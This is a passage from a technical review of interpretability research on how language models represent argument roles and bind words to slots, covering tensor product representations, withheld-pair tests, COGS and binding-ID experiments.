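Later tokens could therefore override an edit that changes only the vector at "lawyer" from agent to patient. The result also means that argument slots in GPT-OSS are not located in any single vector.

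### Does the edit move a word or a modifier?

Moving "polite" from the object to the subject also moves it to an earlier place in the sentence. The edits might therefore have changed only word order. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that make the same change to the order and different changes to the structure:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian."
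- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian."

In both pairs of sentences, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth. But in one pair it moves from a noun in a prepositional phrase to the object, and in the other it moves the other way. If the edits changed only word order, the vectors calculated for one sentence should work equally well on the other.

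They ran the test in both directions, moving the adjective later or earlier, and with relative clauses as well as prepositional phrases:

| Task and structure | Success with the sentence's own edit | Success with the other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Passives, prepositional phrase | 94–100% | 0–3% |
| Tense, prepositional phrase | 100% | 0–7% |
| Passives, relative clause | 99–100% | 0–53% |
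| Tense, relative clause | 98–100% | 4–61% |

With prepositional phrases, the wrong edit almost never worked, which nearly rules out word order as the explanation. The results for relative clauses are less clear. The wrong edit worked 61% of the time in one test with sentences like "The miner who the careful professor stops advises the ambassador" and "The miner stops the careful professor who advises the ambassador". The wrong edit was always less effective than the right one, but word order evidently matters too.

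GPT-OSS may well mix both kinds of role. McCoy and colleagues allow for such mixtures when they explain why it is hard to withhold a slot from the fitting. A mixture would also fit the result for full stops if the vectors at nouns and verbs contain more information about syntax and the vector at the end contains more about word order.

### Four methods from one fit

If a model's vectors are TPRs, then several results that researchers found with separate methods should follow from one formula. Zhang and McCoy derived four of these results and checked the derivations on six models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" with roles for the subject, verb and object.

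The fits accounted for 90 to 94% of the variation in vectors from three sentence-embedding models, but only 64 to 74% in vectors from three language models, including GPT-OSS. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because nobody trained the language models to summarize a sentence at its full stop. Another possible reason is that the language models also represent facts about combinations, such as how likely a chef is to teach a surgeon, which the formula can't capture because it only adds up one contribution from each slot.

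The derivation for analogies is the simplest. The equivalent of the "king" and "queen" analogy for sentences starts from "the doctor will see the chef", subtracts "the doctor will help the judge" and adds "the lawyer will help the judge". The result should be close to "the lawyer will see the chef". In a TPR, the verb and the object cancel out in the subtraction, which leaves

*c*(lawyer, subject) − *c*(doctor, subject)

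Zhang and McCoy calculated this difference from the fit and added it to the vector for the first sentence. They then ranked all 29,645 possible sentences by their similarity to the result. They found the right sentence at least as often with calculated differences as with real ones, although the calculated differences required one vector from the model instead of three.

Because unbinding is linear, the fit also yields linear probes that need no separate training. In ModernBERT, the subject probe was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a trained probe. In the other two sentence-vector models, every probe derived from the fit came within two percentage points of its trained counterpart.

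They also built a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each vector down into a few active features from a long list. Theirs had 159 features, one for each filler in each slot. On average, its reconstructions kept 96% of the variation in the models' vectors, slightly less than those of trained autoencoders.

Zhang and McCoy gave three language models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "linguist". Ordinary activation patching would also need a vector from a second run, in which an actor sees the student. They instead took a real vector from only one run and used the fitted TPR to calculate the difference between the two. They did this for 14 tokens at every layer and scored how far each patch changed the model's answer. The scores for calculated and ordinary patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher in each model.

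This high correlation is less remarkable than it looks, because patches mattered mainly at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late ones, so most other scores were presumably near zero for both methods. But the average difference between the scores was at most 0.0014. Even if all of it came from one token in 14, the average difference at that token would be below 0.02, so the calculated patches were good substitutes.

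The task is too easy to show much about roles. The second sentence already mentions the student, so a model that represented only a bag of concepts could answer correctly by naming the remaining noun. A better test would ask who did the seeing without naming either person again.

The four derivations explain why methods that look unrelated give compatible results. They also mean that these results are not four independent pieces of evidence for TPRs. All four results would follow from atomic pairs as well. The difference between lawyer-as-subject and doctor-as-subject is the same in every sentence even if each is stored as a single item, and a probe, an autoencoder or a patch can treat each pair as an item.

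### What a good fit leaves open

The vectors in these experiments were long enough for a TPR to fit even a code made of atomic pairs. Zhang and McCoy used filler vectors of 128 or 256 numbers for 82 words, and role vectors of four numbers for three roles. McCoy and colleagues confirmed the problem by building a network with an unrelated random vector for every pair and showing that DISCOVER fitted it well. Both teams therefore also tested pairs they had withheld from the fitting.

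Successful edits don't establish that a model represents slots separately from fillers either, as the Othello experiments of Lee and colleagues show. Their model was a small transformer that had learned to predict legal moves. They treated the 64 squares as slots and each square's three possible states (empty, occupied by the current player, or occupied by the opponent) as fillers. Earlier researchers had found a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations. When Lee and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board, these directions and the TPR both gave nearly perfect results.

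They also assigned a random vector to each combination of square and state, and replaced the model's vectors with sums of these. A TPR probe could still identify a square's state 99% of the time.

Other comparisons distinguished the real model from the random code. The TPR gave similar vectors to squares that are close together on the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbors among the vectors were also its neighbors on the board, a much higher share than for the random code. The TPR also reached 99% accuracy with role vectors of only 52 numbers for 64 squares, while a general compression method with the same number of parameters reached 85%. This suggests that the 192 directions share structure, but Lee and colleagues decline to claim that the model itself represents the board as a TPR. They found that with 64 numbers per role vector, a TPR is only another way of writing down the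 separate directions.

Like DISCOVER in its usual form, their method is limited because someone has to know what structure to look for. The squares are an obvious choice for Othello, but linguists disagree about the right list of roles for sentences. None of the schemes that McCoy and colleagues tested on language used thematic roles. A scheme with agents and patients might fit better or worse than one with subjects and objects.

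A good fit also doesn't show that the model makes every distinction in the scheme. Suppose a network records only how far each letter is from the left. Bidirectional roles will fit it perfectly, because the fitting can give the same vector to "third of four" and "third of five". McCoy and colleagues point out that one could remove distinctions until the fit gets worse, but they didn't. They also used the same roles for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, although different layers probably represent different things. The swapped edits with the dancer and the tutor do give evidence for one of these distinctions. If GPT-OSS did not distinguish an adjective on the object from one inside a prepositional phrase, each edit should have worked on the other sentence.

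All of these results come from artificial sentences. In the language tasks for GPT-OSS, every word was a single token, no noun, verb or adjective occurred twice in a sentence, and a short conventional program could have produced all the answers. Ordinary text has pronouns, idioms, and verbs whose arguments the reader has to infer. McCoy and colleagues say that language models may handle such text with a mixture of systematic structure and looser statistical associations, and that they have studied only the systematic part.

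Finally, DISCOVER describes finished vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a bird's feather without explaining how feathers grow, and they don't claim that a transformer ever multiplies a filler vector by a role vector. A parser identified the subject noun for the formula, but GPT-OSS has to identify it from the words.

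## Is a slot represented in the same way whatever fills it?

A good fit alone can't distinguish systematic binding from atomic pairs, so researchers also test the formula on combinations they left out when fitting it.

Even if the formula is fitted without any sentence that has "scientist" as its subject, it can still predict a vector for scientist-as-subject. It gets the vector for "scientist" from sentences where a scientist is the object, and the vector for the subject slot from sentences where other people are the subject. This prediction should be close to what the model computes for "The scientist helped the baker" if binding is systematic, but no better than a guess if pairs are atomic.

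McCoy and colleagues applied this test to the networks they had already studied. They withheld pairs from the formula but not from the networks' training, so the results describe the form of the networks' vectors and don't show how a network would handle a pair it wasn't trained on.

### Withholding pairs from the formula

The test sentences had the form "The captain helped the baker, and the spy helped the poet", and the vector at the final full stop had to encode all four nouns. For each of the four places, McCoy and colleagues chose ten nouns that never occurred there during fitting. They then computed vectors for sentences with one to four of these withheld noun-place pairs and gave the vectors to a decoder trained on the model's own vectors.

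If the pairs were atomic, even an ideal decoder could only identify the leftover nouns and empty places, then guess how they match. There are *n*! ways to put *n* nouns into *n* places, so it would be right 1/*n*! of the time. That is 50% for two withheld pairs, 17% for three and 4% for four. Withholding only one pair can't test this, because the decoder can always find the right answer by elimination.

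The formula did much better than guessing at the middle layer of all seven language models, even for lists of five nouns such as "lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber", which have much less in common than a set of occupations. At the first layer, it sometimes did no better than guessing, or even worse. Decoders easily recovered simple sentences from that layer, so information about the words and their order may reach the full stop before it takes a form that carries over from one noun to another.

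The results depend heavily on how one fits the formula. When McCoy and colleagues withheld all five pairs in a list, the plain formula was never right for any of the three models they checked. They then added a penalty for using many dimensions for the filler and role vectors, and the scores rose to between 86% and 90%, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Without the penalty, the formula had room for an independent entry for every pair, and nothing in the fitting encouraged those entries to be related.

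The penalty makes only the formula more regular, so it can't create the regularity it is supposed to detect in the model's own vectors. If those vectors were irregular, the formula's regular predictions would be wrong and the decoder would fail. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the network they had built from unrelated random vectors with a second one that had a true TPR inside. On withheld pairs, the formula did well for the TPR and failed completely for the random vectors.

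### Where the test fails or proves less

In GPT-OSS, the formula succeeded on withheld pairs in every task except arithmetic. With two withheld pairs, it scored 94% on syllogisms, 100% on code and all three language tasks, and 43% on arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues used these same pairs to set the strength of the penalty, but arithmetic was also the only task where the formula failed on fresh pairs.

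For arithmetic, 50% is too low a standard, because someone who mixes up the 7 and the 4 in 7 × 4 + 2 still gets 30. If the withheld numbers are the two factors in a third of the problems, a guesser gets all of those and half of the others right, or 67% in total. The failure may have occurred because McCoy and colleagues withheld three of the ten digits from each place, which left only seven to learn the place from. Another possible reason is that GPT-OSS had already started calculating, so that later vectors contain products as well as the original numbers.

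The perfect scores on language tasks are probably weaker evidence than the results for full stops. In GPT-OSS, every noun has a vector at its own token, and the model can use token order to tell where the noun is. A formula that predicted the right noun at that token, but nothing useful about its slot, might still do quite well. At the full stop, four nouns share one vector, so the vector itself has to encode which noun is where.

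The single sentence template is also a limitation, because the test can't show whether the reusable slot is "subject" or "second word". McCoy and colleagues chose one template deliberately, since with varied sentences a noun withheld as subject might appear in the same position in another role, and the formula could learn from that.

Also, no noun was withheld from a grammatical role entirely. A noun withheld as subject of the first clause could still be the subject of the second. A model could therefore pass the test by storing "scientist as subject" as a single item and attaching it to either clause by a general rule.

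Zhang and McCoy did test nouns in slots they had not filled during fitting, in a smaller experiment with single-clause sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Seven nouns, including "professor" and "artist", never occurred as subjects during fitting, and seven others never occurred as objects. They fitted the formula to vectors for 19,600 sentences from three sentence-embedding models, then tested it on all 5,145 sentences that had at least one of these nouns in its withheld slot. On average, the formula accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the vectors for those sentences, compared with 97.3% for other new sentences.

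The drop is small, but the share of variation explained is a lenient measure. Much of what "professor" adds to a sentence's vector may be the same whether the professor is the subject or the object. The formula could learn this shared part from the object sentences, miss everything specific to "professor" as a subject, and still account for most of the variation. For sentences, Zhang and McCoy didn't check whether the predicted vectors still showed who saw whom. A more decisive test would withhold a noun from the subject slot in both clauses and count how often the decoder puts it in the right place.

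### The noun, the role and the combination

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a noun's vector is specific to one combination of noun and role in ordinary English text. They chose 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times as subject and ten times as object, and collected the vectors at the nouns themselves. They used six models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Three came from the BabyLM family, which is trained on about as much text as a child might encounter, and three from Pythia, which is trained on far more.

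For each noun in each role, they averaged the vectors over many sentences and split the result into four parts:

noun in a role = overall average + noun part + role part + interaction

The noun part is the difference between that noun's average and the overall average, and the role part is calculated the same way for the role. The interaction is whatever remains. If "lawyer" changed between subject and object in exactly the same way as every other noun, its interaction would be zero. Houghton and colleagues estimated each part from two halves of the data and measured only what the halves had in common, so that random variation between sentences wouldn't count as interaction.

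At the final layer, the noun part made up 83 to 90% of the total for the three parts, the role part 4 to 8%, and the interaction 5 to 9%. (The paper's text gives 5 to 10% for the role part, but in its tables that range is for a comparison between nouns and verbs.) The interaction was almost absent before the first layer and grew with depth. A prediction from the previous token's vector accounted for only 8 to 15% of the interaction, so little of it came directly from the preceding words.

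Houghton and colleagues then removed the noun part and the shared role part from every vector, and trained a probe to distinguish each noun's subject uses from its object uses. The probe was right 80% of the time for the largest BabyLM model and 84% for the largest Pythia model, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. They concluded that the models combine abstract information with structure specific to particular combinations.

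It is tempting to take the interaction as evidence of atomic pairs, stored alongside a general rule. But a pure TPR has an interaction too. Write *f* for a noun's vector and *r* for a role vector, and *F* and *R* for the averages over all nouns and all roles. Each vector is its average plus a difference from that average, so the product has four terms:

*f r*ᵀ = *F R*ᵀ + (*f* − *F*)*R*ᵀ + *F*(*r* − *R*)ᵀ + (*f* − *F*)(*r* − *R*)ᵀ

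The tensor product representation (TPR) of a noun in a role is the sum of the overall average, a noun part, a role part and an interaction. A linear transformation acts on each term separately, so a model's vectors split in the same way if they are a linear transformation of TPRs. The interaction disappears only if all nouns have the same vector, all roles have the same vector, or the transformation maps it to zero.

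For an example, take the earlier code in which the lawyer is (1, 0), the author (0, 1), the agent (1, 0) and the patient (1, 1). The matrix for the lawyer as agent splits as follows:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| Noun part | 0.5, 0.25 | −0.5, −0.25 |
| Role part | 0, −0.25 | 0, −0.25 |
| Interaction | 0, −0.25 | 0, 0.25 |
| Sum: lawyer as agent | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

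Measured by squared length, as in the study, the noun part is 71% of the total for the three parts, and the role part and the interaction are 14% each. The interaction's share is larger than in any of the six models, although this code stores nothing about particular pairs. The probe result is also unsurprising, because the signs in the interaction row flip when the lawyer becomes the patient, so a probe could read the lawyer's role from the interaction alone.

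The interaction is evidence against a purely additive code, which would have none. This evidence calls for some caution, because Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages with no interaction, and networks with a nonlinear step often developed one anyway. But in the widest of these networks, the interaction typically made up only about 0.6% of the total, far less than in the language models.

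One way to test whether the interaction reflects atomic pairs is to try to predict it. In a TPR, the noun part and the interaction both come from *f* − *F*, so the same matrix should turn any noun's noun part into its interaction as subject. Researchers could fit this matrix on some nouns and apply it to others. If each pair had an unrelated item, the prediction would fail. The test would need many more than 49 nouns, because these vectors have at least 768 numbers and a matrix of that size can fit almost any data from so few nouns. It should also include nouns unlike those used for fitting. Otherwise the matrix might succeed only because the model has similar items for similar pairs, such as judge-as-subject and lawyer-as-subject.

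### Why a probe can fail on new nouns

The same algebra shows where a linear probe can carry over to new nouns and where it may fail, even if binding is perfect. Changing a noun's role from patient to agent changes the vector at the noun itself by *f*(*r*ₐ − *r*ₚ)ᵀ, where *r*ₐ and *r*ₚ are the role vectors for agent and patient. Part of this change, *F*(*r*ₐ − *r*ₚ)ᵀ, is the same for every noun, so a probe trained on some nouns can use it to find the role of others, as long as the nouns have enough in common.

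The final full stop has to hold both nouns, *f*₁ and *f*₂. As in the earlier comparison of a sentence with its reversal, swapping them changes the code by

(*f*₁ − *f*₂)(*r*ₐ − *r*ₚ)ᵀ

The average *F* cancels out, so the probe loses the shared part that helped it at the noun.

Suppose we train a probe on "doctor" and "nurse" and test it on "lawyer" and "author". When the lawyer and the author swap roles, the probe's score changes in proportion to the inner product of doctor − nurse and lawyer − author. If the threshold is halfway between the two scores, the probe gets every sentence right when this product is positive and every sentence wrong when it is negative. A score below chance on new nouns, like the one Dawlah and colleagues found with sentence-final vectors, is therefore compatible with perfect binding.

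Another, simpler problem is that a probe given only the sentence's vector can't determine which person we are asking about. For "The lawyer saved the author", the answer to "Is this person the agent?" is "yes" if we mean the lawyer and "no" if we mean the author, but the vector is the same in both cases. During training, the probe can memorize which noun is the target in each pair, but it could predict the target in a new pair only if the targets had something in common, such as always naming the better-paid job.

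Dawlah and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe, which can multiply numbers in the vector with each other. This could help at the noun itself, where unbinding the agent gives the noun's vector if the noun is the agent and zero if it is the patient. The probe then only has to check the length of the result. At the full stop, unbinding the agent always gives some noun's vector, and the probe still has no information about which noun to look for.

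We can fix this by also giving the probe the target noun's vector. In the worked example, multiplying the matrix for "The lawyer saved the author" by the agent's unbinding vector minus the patient's gives (1, −1), which is the lawyer's vector minus the author's. The inner product of this result with the lawyer's vector is 1 and with the author's is −1, so the lawyer is the agent. The same calculation works for any two different nouns whose vectors are equally long. If a noun has never been an agent, we can get its vector from sentences in which it is the patient.

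### Known words in new slots

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, tested what a network does with a pair that was missing from its own training, which none of these experiments did. Networks learn to translate English sentences into logical formulas, but the training sentences have deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" might occur only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Their transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16 to 35% on sentences that tested the gaps. These lower scores varied by 6 to 8 points depending on the random starting point.

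The score covers different problems, so it is weaker evidence against reusable slots than it looks. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) notes that 18 of the 21 kinds of gap are lexical, meaning that a word is new to an otherwise familiar structure, and the other three involve new structures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical kind as learning to fill fixed templates, which is close to putting a new filler into a known slot.

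Later work suggests such gaps aren't especially hard. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a parser trained on the same 32,755 sentences. It scored 100% on all 18 lexical kinds, including nouns that moved from object to subject, but 0% on phrases like "the cake on the plate" when they were objects in training and subjects in the test. A parser built for this purpose is weak evidence about how a language model works, but its success shows that the training sentences contain enough information to learn slots that accept new nouns.

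The format of the logical formulas also causes some of the errors. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas had a large effect on scores. A network may therefore have represented the roles correctly but failed to write the answer in the required form.

Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, avoided that problem by teaching new words to models that had already learned English. They added two made-up nouns to three BERT-family models, THAX for something one sprays or loads and GORX for the place it goes. The models learned them from 12 sentences such as "I sprayed the THAX onto the door", and only the new words' vectors were adjusted.

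They then tested 78 sentence structures, including passives, clefts and questions, with eight verbs. The models preferred the right new noun in 81 to 89% of cases, where chance is 50%. They did somewhat worse when the arguments came in a different order from the training sentences. This shows that a model can use connections it already has to place a noun in slots where it has never encountered that noun. It is less clear that the model used a general rule to do this. The vector for THAX had moved close to those of nouns for plausible things to spray or load, so the model may simply have treated THAX as one of them.

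The models had more trouble with new verbs. Wilson and colleagues taught them a made-up verb that takes unusual subjects and objects, this time with 288 sentences. The models handled questions that kept the nouns in the same order around the verb, but did badly on passives, where the order is reversed. They had apparently learned which nouns come before and after the verb rather than which nouns fill its slots. The models could have learned the active and passive of a familiar verb separately from many examples, but their poor performance on passives of the made-up verb shows that they didn't have a general rule connecting the two.

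These are small models by current standards. Frontier models are difficult to test in the same way because nobody can rule out that "hedgehog" occurred as an object somewhere in their training text, so researchers still need invented words. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) used invented words to test adjectives like "asleep", which English speakers rarely put before a noun ("the asleep child"). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 put familiar adjectives of this type before the noun in 22.5% of cases, compared with 95% for ordinary adjectives. For invented adjectives, the corresponding figures were 75% and 65%. The model put new words into the slot before the noun without extending the exception to them, as one would expect if it had a reusable slot with a list of exceptions.

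New arrangements of familiar operations seem to be harder for models. In *COGITAO* (2025), models including Google's Gemini 3 Pro changed patterns on a grid by moving or rotating shapes. They handled new grid sizes and new objects reasonably well, but did much worse when they had to combine familiar changes in new ways. This contrast resembles the one in COGS between new words and new structures, although the task used grids rather than sentences and Google has since released a stronger model. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) still describes language models as unreliable with new combinations of familiar parts. This may be true of new structures but not of ordinary nouns in ordinary slots.

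### How a regular code can fail on new pairs

One explanation, which McCoy and colleagues illustrated with word2vec, is that a network's code may be regular only for pairs it encountered in training. Training might push the vectors for familiar pairs into a regular pattern because later layers can use it more easily. But if "blacksmith" never occurred as an agent, nothing would push the vector for blacksmith-as-agent into that pattern, and the network could compute a different vector from the one the formula predicts.

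The failure could also come later, if a network computes the right vector for blacksmith-as-agent but its later layers never learned to use it. COGS scores can't distinguish these cases because they depend only on the final answer.

An intervention could help show whether a model's earlier layers fail to produce a general code for roles or its later layers fail to use it. Researchers could train a language model on text in which "blacksmith" is never an agent, fit a tensor product representation (TPR) to its vectors, and test the model on "The blacksmith saved the author". If the model gets the roles wrong, they could replace its vectors with the ones the TPR predicts. If it then answers correctly, its later layers can use the general code, and the earlier ones failed to produce it. If the answer is still wrong and the same replacement works for word-role pairs seen in training, the later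 layers are at least part of the problem.

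## How does a transformer attach a filler to its slot?

A fitted formula doesn't explain how a model makes its vectors or finds the right one to answer a question. Researchers have mostly studied these steps with a simpler problem than who saved whom. For example, a model might be told that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. The model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt links Bob to Thailand.

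### Tags for things that belong together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this problem with tags, which they call binding IDs. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" contain one tag, and the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" contain another. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's. In their formula, the tag is simply added to the rest:

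vector at a person = *g*(person) + *p*ₖ

vector at a country = *h*(country) + *c*ₖ

Here *g* and *h* stand for whatever identifies the person or the country. The tag of the *k*th pair is *p*ₖ for people and *c*ₖ for countries. An additive code is enough because every noun has its own vector.

If the vector at "France" contains only the country and its tag, researchers should be able to replace it with the vector for the first country in another prompt, such as Italy, without changing the tag. The model should then place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability, and the answers of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model were consistent with it. They replaced the vectors at all layers but left those at later tokens unchanged, so the experiment tests how the model uses its vectors but not how it creates them.

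If tags decide the answer, the position of the vectors in the prompt also shouldn't matter. LLaMA's attention heads use position only when they compare tokens, so the researchers could make the heads treat Alice's vectors as if they were in Bob's position, and vice versa. This had almost no effect on the answers. When they moved the countries instead, the model slightly favored whichever country now came later, regardless of whom the question was about.

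They then edited only the tags. In each of 500 samples, they subtracted the first country's vector from the second's, then averaged the results. Averaging cancels out the individual countries and leaves *c*₂ − *c*₁. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. The table shows the share of answers that still matched the original text, corrected for answers the model tends to give anyway.

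| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing. Either edit alone ruins the answers, but making both gives Alice and France matching tags again and restores the answers.

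The tags also work outside the task they come from. With three people and three countries, where guessing gives 33%, the model scored 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from prompts about who likes which food, and 71% with tags from prompts about colored shapes. With random vectors it scored 31%. (Feng and Steinhardt later helped to build propositional probes on these tags.)

But models don't always use tags. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu, a model with 13 billion parameters, multiple-choice prompts that began with lines such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They made a second prompt with the two letters swapped and copied its vectors into the first, but only from the ends of the lines, where both prompts have the same words. This almost completely reversed the model's answers. If the model used tags, the answers should have stayed the same, because the copied vectors would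 contain the same words and tags as the ones they replaced. The vector at the end of "Negative" must therefore contain information about the letter itself.

### Why a tag is not a slot

Under the proposal, the lawyer and the author in "The lawyer saved the author and the judge thanked the chef" would share one tag, and the judge and the chef would share another. Swapping the tags of the author and the chef should make the model answer that the lawyer saved the chef. A tensor product representation (TPR) with only general roles can't distinguish which subject goes with which object, but adding a tag as an extra factor could fix this.

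However, the lawyer and the author would also share a tag in "The author saved the lawyer", so the tag shows that they took part in the same event but not who saved whom.

These experiments neither find a slot nor rule one out. In the formula, *p* might mark the resident and *c* the place of residence, but they might also only distinguish people from countries, since the resident is always a person and the place is always a country. The method would also miss a role vector if there were one. Suppose the vector at "France" is really *h*(France) + *r* + *c*₁, where *r* marks the place of residence. The vector at "Thailand" contains the same *r*, so subtracting one vector from the other removes *r*.

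Feng and Steinhardt extended the task to statements with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", and the edits worked almost perfectly for every choice of known and unknown parts. But names, countries and hobbies are again three different kinds of word.

### Order of mention

The first pair in a prompt always gets the first tag, so the tag could be little more than the pair's position in the prompt. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui tested this on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024). Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes; one began "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in unfinished sentences such as "Box Z contains the" and looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers, the vectors lined up along one direction in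 the order the boxes appeared in the prompt.

Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in six equal steps. In one prompt, the answer changed from "coffee" to "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". These answers follow the order of the list, except that "map" appears twice and "coat" is skipped. The items occupy successive intervals along the direction, and a step doesn't always land in the next one.

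The prompts began with phrases of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", to distinguish the boxes' order from their token positions. These phrases move every box to a later token but leave the first box first. The coordinate along the direction followed the order closely and had almost no correlation with the length of the phrase.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote the prompts so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with no object in any box. The coordinates of objects and boxes still matched almost as well as before. They concluded that the direction mainly encodes order, not a relation between objects and boxes. This is strong evidence against treating the direction as a slot, because the boxes kept their places in the order even when no predicate took them as arguments.

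*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) comes closer to testing for slots, with texts in which each person has several attributes. One example is "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by a similar sentence about Jose. The study predicts two numbers from the vector at each city, one for the person (first, second and so on) and one for the relation (birthplace or residence). In the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, two to five directions were enough to fit both numbers almost perfectly. The cities form a grid when plotted along the best two directions, with people along one side and relations along the other.

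Interventions showed that the models use this grid. The prompt was an analogy whose answer was Jose's city ("like Sean to Perm, Jose to?"), and the researchers moved that city's vector across the grid. The model favored the city most when its vector was in the cell for Jose's residence. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions made answers much worse, while doing so along random directions had little or no effect.

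The number for the relation might still be a count of cities within each description. To test this, the researchers kept the first person's description as it was and changed the order within the others. A fit to the original texts still predicted the numbers in the reordered ones with an *R*² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. This is good evidence that the grid reflects more than order, but the score also covers the number for the person, and the score for the relation alone may be lower.

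It is less clear whether the grid is the same for different subject matter. A fit for one kind of text often did badly on another until the researchers shifted the vectors by an average difference. This improvement is weak evidence for a shared structure, because their formula has a separate shift for each cell, and choosing the shift already requires the two numbers that the fit is supposed to predict.

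Birthplace and residence are slots in a person's record, and this experiment separates them from order of mention better than the earlier experiments did. But the two slots belong to different predicates, "was born in" and "lives in". The grid doesn't distinguish the two slots of a single predicate, which a model must do to keep the saver apart from the one saved.

### Three ways to find the answer

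With more pairs, order alone no longer works well. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and proposed that the models use three mechanisms at once to find an answer. The positional mechanism retrieves the answer from a clause based on its position, such as second. The lexical mechanism retrieves it from the clause that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

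They distinguished the three with pairs of prompts like these:

- In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves.
- In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

They copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. What the model then answers depends on what the copied vector contains:

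| Content of the copied vector | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Second clause | jam |
| Clause about Ann | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that matters | tea |

With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby clauses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a simple model of how the three mechanisms combine in Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and measured how closely its predicted probabilities matched Gemma's on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.95 on average with all three mechanisms. With exact position alone it scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every clause the same probability (0.50).

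These models need the pointer because information in them flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim, so a question about Tim can lead to it, but the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model must first use the vector at "tea" to find out which word it needs, and then go back for that word.

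To check that the copied vector contained a pointer rather than the answer, the researchers copied it from a second prompt whose answer, "cod", doesn't occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod". When they copied the vector from one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so by that layer the vector contained the answer.

Which mechanism helps most therefore depends on whether the answer comes first or last in its clause. If this also holds for verbs like "saved", a model would answer "Who saved the author?" mainly with a pointer after an active sentence and mainly with the lexical mechanism after a passive one, although the lawyer is the agent in both. The experiments can't separate word order from role, because people always came before foods and only people could love anything.

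### Variables in small programs

A variable in a computer program is like an argument slot in that it can hold different values. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer (37.8 million parameters) on 17-line programs. A line might be "k = 2", "j = k" or "w = j", and the last line asks for the value of a variable. To find the value of w, the network has to trace w to j, j to k and k to 2. Some programs required four such steps, and all contained irrelevant assignments.

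The network learned this in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and scored about 12%. It then found a shortcut, giving the digit from the first line or sometimes the second, which raised the score to 56%. After another long period, it learned to follow the chain and got over 99.9% of new programs right. It kept the shortcut for programs whose answer was in the first line and followed the chain where the shortcut would fail.

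Wu and colleagues traced the method by activation patching, using pairs of programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain. When the shortcut didn't apply, the digit moved along the chain from line to line, usually one or two layers at a time. One attention head in the middle layers helped with both the second and the third step. This is some evidence of a general rule, since we wouldn't expect a network that had memorized each step separately to use the same head for both.

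They also found 10 directions in the residual stream that indicate the digit and 26 that indicate the variable's name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did 87.08% of the time. A vector therefore has one part for the variable and another for its value, much like a role and a filler.

The analogy is limited because a program names its variables, whereas no word in "The lawyer saved the author" names the agent slot. The network could also have learned individual letter-digit pairs, since 26 letters and 10 digits make only 260 of them. The first line of every program assigns a digit, so across 450,000 training programs, each pair appears more than 1,700 times on average in the first lines alone. A better test of systematic binding would leave some pairs out of training.

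### Circuits for particular roles

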